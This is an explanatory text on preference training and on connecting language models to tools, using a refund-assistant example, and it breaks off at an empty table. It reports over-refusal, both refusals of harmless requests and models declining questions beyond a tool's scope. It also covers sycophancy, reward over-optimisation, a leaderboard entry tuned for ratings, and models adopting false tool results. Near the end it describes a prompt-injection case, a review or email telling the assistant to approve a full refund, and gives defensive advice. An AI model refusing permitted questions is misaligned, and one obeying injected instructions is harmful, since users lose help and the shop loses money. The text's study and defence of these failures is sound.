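Preference training can improve both the style of a model's answers and its abilities, though critics used to dismiss it as a change of style. Lambert points out that style is part of what makes an answer useful. In his side-by-side examples, models keep the same facts after preference training but put the definition first and break up long blocks of text. In the open Tülu 3 recipe, the preference stage also improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following over supervised fine-tuning alone, with similar gains reported for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

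These gains depend on careful work. Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team chose to release a version that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning than the versions with the highest chat scores.

### Warning signs and remedies

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. In 2022 Anthropic split its comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a language model against only one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test takes few resources but, like other tests on held-out comparisons, misses any bias that the labellers share. A sudden jump in the KL divergence is another warning sign, though according to Lambert it may just indicate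 a bug.

Builders should also read the responses. Lambert lists stock phrases, repetition, hedging, excessive apologies and refusals of harmless requests as common symptoms in early chat models. Growing length is another symptom. High user ratings are weak evidence that a model is free of these problems. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where its long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled answers took it to second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

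Sycophancy needs a separate test. The refund shop could ask the assistant the same policy questions with and without a customer's wrong belief included, and reply "Are you sure?" to correct answers. The test should also include customers who are right, such as one who insists on $94.10 when the assistant has offered $84.10. Otherwise a model that contradicts everybody would pass.

If the test finds a problem, the shop should look first at the comparisons in which the customer was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing such groups separately and changing their weight before training. Using a lower β or stopping training earlier would also limit the damage, but the tone would improve less.

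*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) retrained a model to resist user pressure without using any labels. The model answered each true/false question several times and predicted how those answers would split. The reward favoured accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted. The share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers did about as well with much less computation, so this one makes most sense where labels are scarce. It also rewards what the model already believes, so it doesn't help when that belief is wrong.

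A change to the prompt may be enough. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubois and colleagues in which rewording the user's claim as a neutral question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The shop's harness could turn "These shoes qualify for a refund" into "Do these shoes qualify for a refund?" and leave out the customer's profile when the model applies the policy.

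## Connecting a model to calculators, code interpreters and search

Preference training can make a refund assistant more polite, but the assistant needs a tool to find out whether a parcel has arrived. The model only writes the request to use the tool. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* explains that the developer's own program runs the tool and passes the result back.

### One tool call from start to finish

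A call begins before the customer writes anything. The harness puts a description of each tool into the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The shop's order lookup might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order. Returns items, prices paid, payment method and delivery date.",
  "input_schema": {
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Eight digits, from the confirmation email"}
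    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a customer writes that everything in order 40718823 arrived broken. The model, which has learned in training to use such descriptions, writes a tool call:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "40718823"}}
```

The harness recognises the format and pauses the model. It checks that the tool exists and that the order number has the right form, then looks up the order in the shop's database. It adds the result to the context, for example that three items totalling $94.10 were delivered yesterday. The model continues from the longer text and may reply or make another call.

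A long addition works the same way. Asked for the sum of two 20-digit numbers, a model with a code interpreter can write

`print(38472916550283749166 + 91827364509182736455)`

Python handles whole numbers of any length, so it returns 130300281059466485621. The model no longer has to carry digits, but it still has to copy 40 digits into the code and the 21-digit result into its answer.

Errors can enter at five points.

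| Step | In the long addition | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | The model writes a sum without running code | It promises a refund without looking up the order |
| Choosing the tool | It searches the web for the sum | It calls the product catalogue and gets today's price instead of the price paid |
| Writing the arguments | It drops a digit | It sends the number of the customer's previous order |
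| Getting the result | The code stops with an error | The delivery record is a day old |
| Using the result | It miscopies a digit | It writes $84.10 instead of $94.10 |

The harness catches only some errors in tool calls. It can reject an order number with the wrong number of digits, but it can't catch a valid number that belongs to a different order. If a call takes five steps, each step goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the call succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and a task that needs three such calls succeeds about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). In practice, the most error-prone steps differ from task to task. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, the few errors that remained with a code interpreter came from the first and last rows of the table.

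### How models learn to call tools

Early methods such as PAL and ReAct, both from 2022, put a few worked examples in the prompt. PAL's examples led the model to write its reasoning as a program for an interpreter to run, and ReAct's led it to alternate between reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search. Toolformer (2023) instead changed the model's weights by having it insert tool calls into ordinary text, then training it on the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict.

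Models are now usually trained to use tools in two stages. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes these stages for code. The model first imitates worked examples to learn the format. It then practises by reinforcement learning with a real interpreter and is rewarded for correct final answers.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, describe both stages in unusual detail. They gathered 144 kinds of reasoning and planning task, trained on 107 and kept 37 for testing. For the first stage, they collected 6,500 correct GPT-4o solutions that mixed text with code. In the second stage, the model made five attempts at each problem and could run up to eight scripts per attempt, each for at most 60 seconds. A correct answer earned 1 point. Following the format added 0.1, breaking it subtracted 0.1, and running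 past six turns also subtracted 0.1.

Both stages have to leave out the text that the interpreter wrote. In the first stage, the loss is

loss = −Σⱼ δⱼ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) / Σⱼ δⱼ

where δⱼ is 1 if the model wrote token j and 0 if the interpreter did. Without this mask, training would also teach the model to predict the interpreter's output, which is the guessing that the tool should replace.

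The table shows the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 37 test tasks.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only, no extra training | 44.1% |
| Code interpreter, no extra training | 44.4% |
| After imitating examples | 60.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with the problems in a better order | 72.4% |

GPT-4o with its own code interpreter scored 70.9%.

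The order of the problems matters because this kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Chen and colleagues estimated the chance p that the model would solve each problem, and ranked the problems by 4p(1 − p). This score is 1 when p is 50%, 0.36 when p is 90%, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. They started training with the high-scoring problems and added the rest in stages.

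The interpreter barely helped the untrained model. The gain after training didn't come only from the tool, because GPT-4o's examples also taught the model how to approach the problems. A smaller model also improved, though by less, when the researchers trained it on the same number of text-only or code-only solutions. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models usually come trained to use tools, so a company that rents one can skip this training.

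*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* found that complete records of real tool use gave training a far stronger start than synthetic records assembled from parts. Training a model while it runs code is slow because the model's processors wait for scripts to finish. Chen and colleagues moved the scripts to separate machines, which reduced compute from about 4,500 to 1,845 GPU hours according to one of their figures, and by 39% according to another.

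### Why a tool makes new solutions reachable

In theory, reinforcement learning without tools cannot teach a model to produce a response that had zero probability before training. The ideal solution for preference training multiplies each response's starting probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The same holds for training with verifiable rewards. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a tool removes this limit.

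A model's support for a given prompt is the set of responses with a probability above zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so a more useful notion is empirical support, the set of responses with a probability of at least ε, where ε might be one in a million.

The proof has two parts. First, a model with a tool can always ignore it, so it can still produce anything that it could produce without the tool. Second, some responses become reachable only with the tool. Lin and Xu imagine a function called a random oracle, which gives every input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. A model that can call the function gets the string at once. A model that can't has to guess, so for a response y that contains the string,

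P(y without the tool) = P(y with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

With m = 20, the factor is already about one in a million. For a large enough m, some ε lies between the two probabilities, and the response is in one model's empirical support but not in the other's.

The argument assumes that the two set-ups share the same underlying model, that this model has a reasonable chance of writing the right call, and that the tool's output can't be guessed. A random oracle's output is unguessable by definition, but a real hash function is a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in text, as is long addition. The theorem proves that some problems of this kind exist, but not how many real tasks resemble them.

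The first part also has a weak point. It shows that a model can leave its tool unused, but a model trained to call tools may call one when it shouldn't. A text-only solution that was just above the threshold could then fall below it.

### Why token budgets matter

Lin and Xu's second argument is about length, and it applies to procedures that a model could work through in text. They call a strategy feasible if the model can carry out some version of it within a token budget that covers the prompt, the model's writing and everything passed to and from the tool. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, while a model working in text has to write out every check. At ten tokens per check, a limit of 16,384 tokens leaves room for about 1,600 checks. Whatever the budget, a large enough problem will exceed it in text but not in code.

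This assumes that the program stays the same length as the problem grows, which is true only if the data can reach the program without passing through the model. A short script can solve a system of 1,000 equations if it reads them from a file, but the code becomes long if the model has to type in the million coefficients. Likewise, if a prompt contains two 1,000-digit numbers, the model has to copy them out in full, so the interpreter mainly prevents errors and saves much less text. The theorem also doesn't account for running time, and a script that takes a week is useless in a live chat.

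### The experiments in mathematics

Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on two years of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

| Test | Attempts (k) | With Python | Text only |
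|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 16 | 72.3% | 55.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the gap between the model with Python and the text-only model hardly shrank as both got more attempts, which suggests that the tool did more than make the model more reliable. With 256 attempts, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and missed about nine (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. The AIME result at 256 attempts is weaker evidence, since ten percentage points there amount to only three problems.

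The text-only model in this comparison appears to be Qwen3-8B before any reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. This is less of a concern because earlier work found that text-only reinforcement learning helps mostly on the first attempt, and that a model given many attempts can do worse than it did before the training. A comparison with the text-only model that Lin and Xu also trained would have settled the question.

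The gains were largest on problems that a standard algorithm can solve. But the model with Python still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as most abstract. Its transcripts suggest that Python helped with parts of these problems. In one geometry problem, the model reduced the question to an equation, then had Python test all 10,000 combinations of two whole numbers. In another, it used Python to try out a conjecture before attempting a proof.

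The trained model usually wrote about 4,000 tokens before its first script, and Lin and Xu tried to make it use code sooner. They first added a small reward bonus for early code, but this made training collapse. The training method rescales each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the spread. Suppose four attempts are all correct and, with the bonus, earn 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.98. Rescaling turns these rewards into about +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3, so training penalizes two correct answers for using code late. Adding a capped bonus after the rescaling solved the problem. The first script then came at about 1,000 tokens and the average number of scripts rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change, so the number of calls is a poor measure of success. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved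 Preference Learning*, list both too few and too many calls among the common faults of models that use tools.

### Tasks beyond mathematics

*Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine kinds of task, including puzzles, logic, planning problems from business and school physics. It compared three ways for a model to solve each task: using text alone, writing a single program whose output was the answer, and calling an interpreter repeatedly.

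| Model | Text only | One program | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 43.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.8% | 52.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.9% | 36.6% | 55.3% |

Repeated tool calls helped all four models on average, and the two largest gained most. Scores on puzzles such as Sudoku improved by 24 to 42 points, which makes sense because a program can search the possibilities. Physics scores fell for every model, by 4 to 24 points. These results show that tools help on average, but they don't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that tools help consistently across domains.

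An average can hide such differences. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, the untrained Qwen2.5 model gained 0.3 points overall, but its score rose from 22.3% to 33.7% on one collection of symbolic tasks and fell from 80.4% to 70.4% on another that contains more language and common-sense questions.

Tools did not save tokens in practice either, as Qwen3-8B used 15,462 tokens per problem with repeated calls instead of 11,942. The overhead slightly lowered accuracy when the budget was below about 8,000 tokens. Lin and Xu's argument is about problems too large to solve in text, but most of these test problems were probably small enough to attempt with or without tools. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual tests for including many questions that models can answer without a tool. These questions lower the measured gain, so the shop should report results separately for the requests its assistant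 gets wrong without tools.

### Search and retrieval

A search tool gives the model text instead of a calculated answer. In a typical retrieval system, a program first cuts the shop's documents into passages and builds an index. Some indexes record which words each passage contains. Others store an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the model sends a query, the program ranks the passages by how well they match it and puts the best few into the context.

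Lin and Xu informally extend their argument to search. A model without search has to guess what a document contains, so search helps more when the content is harder to guess. A model might guess a 30-day return period because many shops have one, but it has practically no chance of guessing a ten-digit tracking number. Search results can change or be wrong, which affects the model's answers but not this argument.

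Training a model to use search resembles training it to use a code interpreter. In Search-R1, a 2025 method that Lin and Xu summarise, the model alternates between reasoning and search queries and is rewarded for its final answer. A mask excludes the retrieved text from the training loss, so the model does not learn from that text directly.

The effect of tools on factual errors varies widely. In Ghoshal and Al-Bustami's small test, planning and a fact database together removed 38% of GPT-4o's errors on questions about events. In Wu and colleagues' test, compulsory web search gave GPT-5.5 only 7% of the possible improvement. The newer model probably knew more of the answers already, but the two tests also used different questions. The shop should count its assistant's correct answers, wrong answers and refusals with and without search, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the remaining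 failures are wrong answers or refusals.

A small fault in a query can make search results worse. This happened when Anthropic launched web search for its Claude models and the models kept needlessly adding "2025" to queries. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that a better tool description fixed the problem.

### Few tools or many

Every tool description takes up space in the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five workplace services and 58 tools, whose descriptions use about 55,000 tokens before anyone asks a question. Similar names also lead models to pick the wrong tool. One remedy is to give the model a tool that searches for other tools. The prompt then holds only this search tool and a few common ones, and the harness loads other descriptions when the model looks for them. In Anthropic's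 internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic was testing a feature it sells, and the newer model gained less from it.

The refund assistant needs only a few tools, and Anthropic sees little benefit from tool search when there are fewer than about ten. The shop would gain more by designing each tool around a task. One lookup that returns the customer's orders, payments and notes together leaves fewer chances for error than three lookups that the model has to combine. Anthropic also advises returning readable names instead of long codes, because models tend to get the codes wrong, and leaving out fields the model doesn't need. In one example, a shorter result took 72 tokens instead of 206.

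A tool description can be formally complete without showing whether the model should write a date as "2026-12-05" or "5 Dec". Adding sample calls to these descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's tests.

### Single calls or a script

When a task needs many calls, the model can make them one at a time or write a script that makes them all. In Anthropic's example, the task is to find which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. Separate calls put more than 2,000 expense lines into the context, and the model has to add them up. If the model writes a script instead, the interpreter does the sums and returns only the two or three names. On complex research tasks, scripts cut average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal retrieval test rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

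Separate calls also add computation that token counts don't measure, according to a second paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, which is unrelated to the algebra study. While a tool runs, the server may discard its stored calculations for the conversation so far and have to repeat them afterwards.

However, a script hides the intermediate results from the model. A model that reads a single order might notice that the customer has already had a refund, but a script written to add up prices wouldn't check for one. The shop should use direct calls for individual customers and a script for tasks like a monthly check of thousands of refunds.

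### A shared protocol and useful error messages

Without a common format, five assistants that each use 20 services need 100 connections. With a common format, each assistant and service only has to support it once, for a total of 25 implementations. The most widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An assistant gets a list of tools from a server, then calls one by sending its name and arguments, much like the order lookup above. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits, though automated systems probably account for many of these.

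The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made it stateless, so a server no longer has to keep track of earlier requests from the same assistant. A company can now spread requests over several identical servers without special routing (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol standardises the format of a call but does not fix poor tool descriptions.

The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page defines a tool error as a result that the model reads and can recover from, and a protocol error as an error that the model never sees. A change to the specification reclassified invalid arguments as tool errors. If a model tries to book a flight for a date in the past, it now gets a message about the date and can try again.

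An error message should include instructions for fixing the problem. If the model receives only "Error 400", it may repeat the same call or invent an answer. The refund assistant's lookup could instead return: "Order numbers have eight digits and this one has seven. Ask the customer to check the confirmation email." The second sentence matters because a model told only that a digit is missing might add one and retrieve somebody else's order.

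## Finding out when a tool makes answers worse

A tool can raise a model's average score and still make some of its answers worse. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 800 of 1,000 test questions right without the order lookup and 850 with it. The lookup may have corrected 50 wrong answers and made no right ones wrong, or corrected 150 and made 100 wrong. To find out which, the shop has to run the same questions with and without the tool, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results question by question.

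### Answers that disappear when a tool is available

Describing a tool in the prompt makes some models stop answering questions they could otherwise answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten narrow tools, including a weather lookup and a currency converter, and 50 pairs of questions for each tool. In each pair, one question needed the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other was on the same subject but outside the tool's function ("Which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather?"). Six models received the second kind of question first with no tool, and then with the tool available but no instruction to use or avoid it.

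Without the tool, the models got 98.2% of these questions right. With it, they got 63.5%.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Questions on which it called the tool | Correct, tool available and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
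| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so unneeded calls can't explain most of its failures. In one case it correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but with the weather lookup available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called the tool on most questions, and those calls probably caused many of its errors. A test that only counted unneeded calls would rank Flash-Lite above Grok, which called the tool twice as often but got everything right.

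Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's function as the limit of what they may answer. The results by subject fit this explanation, since accuracy fell most on questions closest to what the tool did. When given a tool for definite integrals, the median model correctly answered only 37% of the questions about indefinite integrals.

An earlier successful tool call in the same conversation had mixed effects. Of the 1,056 correct answers that became wrong when the tool was made available, 410 became correct again after the earlier call, but another 232 that had stayed correct became wrong. The models answered each question only once in each set-up, so some of these answers might have changed anyway.

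The last column of the table shows results with a short instruction added to the system prompt. The instruction was that tools are optional and don't limit the questions the models may answer, and that the models should answer directly when the tool doesn't suit the question. This raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

The instruction also made some models worse at questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and average accuracy across all six models rose from 79.7% to 88.2%. The shop should therefore test its own model on both kinds of question before keeping such an instruction.

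The study used older models, so it is unclear how far this applies to the leading models of late 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI launched with a set of tools for agents, lost nothing, so training on tool use may prevent the problem. But GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, also lost almost nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers. The test is easy to repeat whenever the shop changes its model. For example, the shop could ask the model how to measure a foot for shoes, with the order lookup switched on and then off.

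### Right answers that turn wrong

Tools can also lead a model away from an answer it would have got right. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B-A17B 11,572 questions about images, first without tools and then with web search and Python. Overall accuracy rose from 57.81% to 60.13%, but 9.70% of the answers went from right to wrong, which is about one in six of those that were right without tools. The net gain implies that about 12% went from wrong to right.

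One of these questions could be answered from a map of mined areas. Without tools, the model correctly linked the large area marked as ironstone workings to longwall mining. With tools, it ran five searches and found that fireclay occurs with coal and that longwall mining is common for coal. These results led it to rely on the searches instead of the map, and it chose the wrong area.

Some reversals would happen without any tool, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right whether or not it has tools. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that it is right without tools and wrong with them is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The 9.70% includes such chance reversals, so it overstates how often the tools made an answer worse.

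The shop can estimate how many right answers turn wrong by chance by running the no-tool set-up twice and counting them. If 10% of answers go from right to wrong with the tool and 6% do so between two runs without it, the tool probably accounts for about four percentage points. Each model needs its own baseline. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the number of results that changed between two runs ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

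Training a model to call tools doesn't ensure that the calls help. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two agents that their developers had trained to examine images by running code. They compared each agent's results on the questions where it called a tool with its results on the same questions when the prompt forbade code.

| Result on questions with a tool call | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
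|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Tool repaired the answer | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Tool broke the answer | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tool fixes and breaks nearly equal numbers of answers. Guo and colleagues also deleted the tool's result while keeping the call, then deleted the call while keeping the result. DeepEyesV2 performed closer to normal with only the call than with only the result, so what the tool returned often made little difference. Both agents are small, and stronger models may use tool results better.

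Rewards can encourage needless tool calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during training. They then continued training but deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct attempt. Calls on the test problems fell by two thirds, and accuracy fell by about one point.

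They also tested commercial models on school mathematics problems. On the problems that each model found easy, access to Python lowered GPT-5.2's score from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 98.0% to 86.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 71.0% to 72.8%. The true drops are probably somewhat smaller, because a problem counted as easy if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without tools, so the easy set includes some lucky results. On the hard problems, Python raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 11.9% to 62.9%, so removing the tool would have been a poor remedy.

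As a remedy, Pan and colleagues let the model reconsider through an optional action that sends the original image, the question and everything found so far to the same model with its tools switched off. The model decides when to use it. Accuracy rose from 60.13% to 64.67%, while the model wrote only about 5% more reasoning. Simply telling the model to think more before acting lowered its score on two of the three benchmarks where they tried it.

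Part of the gain seems to come from simply offering the action. On a benchmark of factual questions about images, the action raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and a dummy version that returned only a placeholder raised it by 5.5. The full version did better than the dummy on all three benchmarks where Pan and colleagues compared them. The full version also helped a second 2026 model, Kimi-K2.5, so the method is not specific to Qwen.

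### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can make a model's reasoning worse even when the final answer is correct. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied this in *From Proof to Program* (2025), using competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 of these problems. In a typical failure, a model asked for the smallest possible value of some quantity uses code to try many values and reports the smallest one it found, which may be right but isn't a proof. The same model derives the minimum when it has no code interpreter.

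Using a program to test a pattern on a limited range of numbers can lead to a false conclusion. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who tested only those values might conclude that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured the reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with the right final answer. First, GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions, in random order, and chose the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, method or calculation. The second measure was the share of a reference solution's steps that were missing from the model's solution. The third came from a small model trained to judge whether individual steps are correct. The table gives averages over the seven models.

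| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing (lower is better) | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Score from the step-checking model | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The largest gain in correct answers was 19.3 points, for o4-mini. Arithmetic errors became less common with code, while errors of logic and assumption became more common.

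The average decline in reasoning is small, and each measure has weaknesses. A solution can lack reference steps because it uses a different valid method. The step-checking model gave GPT-4.1 a much higher score than GPT-5, which suggests that it judges long solutions poorly. The models also solved more problems with code, and if the extra problems were harder, the solutions to them may have lowered the scores on the last two measures.

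The researchers also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as most suspicious, and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. This result supports the measures, but it gives little evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary solutions.

Heavy tool use did not always go with worse reasoning. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, yet GPT-5 preferred its solutions with code to those without 58.6% of the time. GPT-5 also slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with code. GPT-5's own solutions followed the usual pattern. With code, correct answers rose from 67.5% to 71.9%, but the solutions without code won 56% of the comparisons. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result needs repeating on current ones.

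Two remedies helped GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code and its output only as hints. The judge preferred the new solutions 52.7% of the time, but correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was DPO training on pairs of solutions that had the same results but differed in how much they relied on code. The judge preferred the retrained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and correct answers rose slightly to 27.6%. However, the step-checking model's score fell under both remedies.

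For a refund, the amount may be all that matters. The reasoning matters more when the assistant has to explain a refusal or when staff will apply the same reasoning to other cases. The shop could have staff compare the assistant's explanations for requests it gets right both with and without the tool, without telling them which explanations were written with it.

### Outside information that displaces good knowledge

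Web search can make a model's estimates worse. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In a preliminary experiment, four models answered 25 questions from each of four datasets, with and without web search. Search gave the better estimate in only 39.8% of the comparisons. It raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve with search, but it had only 32 usable comparisons and the change was not statistically significant.

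Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already estimate well. This fits Gemini 3 Pro, but in their main experiment Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger typical error than GPT-5.2 before either could search. The choice of questions may matter more, because the researchers had calculated the answers from raw data and the exact figures did not appear in published sources. Search could return only related figures, which a model might copy instead of making its own estimate. The experiment provides little evidence about questions that a web page answers directly.

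In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that tools helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Direct access to tools raised Qwen3-8B's score on GAIA, a test of tasks that often require lookup, from 4.8% to 15.2%. It lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 44.9% to 39.9%. The drop is about ten questions out of 198, so chance could explain some of it, but the larger Qwen3-32B lost 6.5 points on the same test.

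Case studies show two ways a tool can make answers worse. In one, the model had learned the correct value of an identifier, but search returned a wrong value, which the model's code used in the final calculation. In another, the searches found nothing useful and the model gave no answer, although it had answered correctly without tools.

In one system, where one model planned and others ran the tools, the GPQA score rose from 42.4% to 58.6% when the planning model reasoned in writing before the first tool call. The number of tool calls fell from 72 to 5, so much of the improvement may have come from using tools less.

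Search can also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved answers to answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. The second effect was strongest in models that reason at length. A test of search should therefore include some unanswerable questions.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake and keep outdated knowledge when search has found something better. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and several open-weight models on facts that had changed since their training. Search raised accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27 to 42 points. But with its normal search tool, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results 53.6% of the time, without opening a page. In one case, it named a PayPal chief executive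 who had been replaced five months earlier.

In controlled tests, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Opening pages may not explain the whole difference, since models may open them more often for some kinds of question. In a more direct test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

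A general instruction to trust search results, or to trust the model's memory, would therefore fix one mistake and encourage the other. The shop should specify which source to use for each kind of fact. The order database should override the model's memory of prices and deliveries, while a question about cleaning leather shoes may need no search.

### False results and hidden instructions

Models often accept a tool's result when it is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with plausible but false results from web search, a code interpreter and a second language model. The models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool on average, and 68.0% of those from web search. Sometimes a model's written reasoning included doubts about the result, or even the right answer, before the model adopted the false one.

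Recent models can still trust tools too much. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 accepted a false claim from a tool in 14 of 24 conversations, and in 7 of 24 when the researchers repeated the test four days later. The samples were small and the task was artificial. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also describes a case where models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 relied too much on a tool's verdict that an answer was correct.

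The evidence on warnings in the prompt is mixed. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that asking models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found only modest gains from telling models to be sceptical. Giving the model independent evidence seems more dependable than warning it. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 had a reliable second tool for checking the claim, and it used that tool and answered correctly in all 144 conversations. Real checking tools are seldom perfect, so this is close to a best case.

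*Don't Blindly Trust It* also provides a useful test, in which the same tool gives the model correct results, false results or no results. If the model makes more errors with false results than with none, it is abandoning knowledge it could have used. The shop could try this by having its return policy search sometimes return an old version.

Retrieved text may also contain instructions. A product review or an email could include an instruction to approve a full refund, and the model might follow it because it receives the shop's own instructions as text too. Builders should therefore treat everything a tool returns as data. They can have the harness mark where retrieved text begins and ends, and use the prompt to instruct the model not to follow instructions inside it. Neither measure is certain to work, but the harness still enforces the $100 limit if the model follows a false instruction.

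The table gives a test and a remedy for each symptom.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
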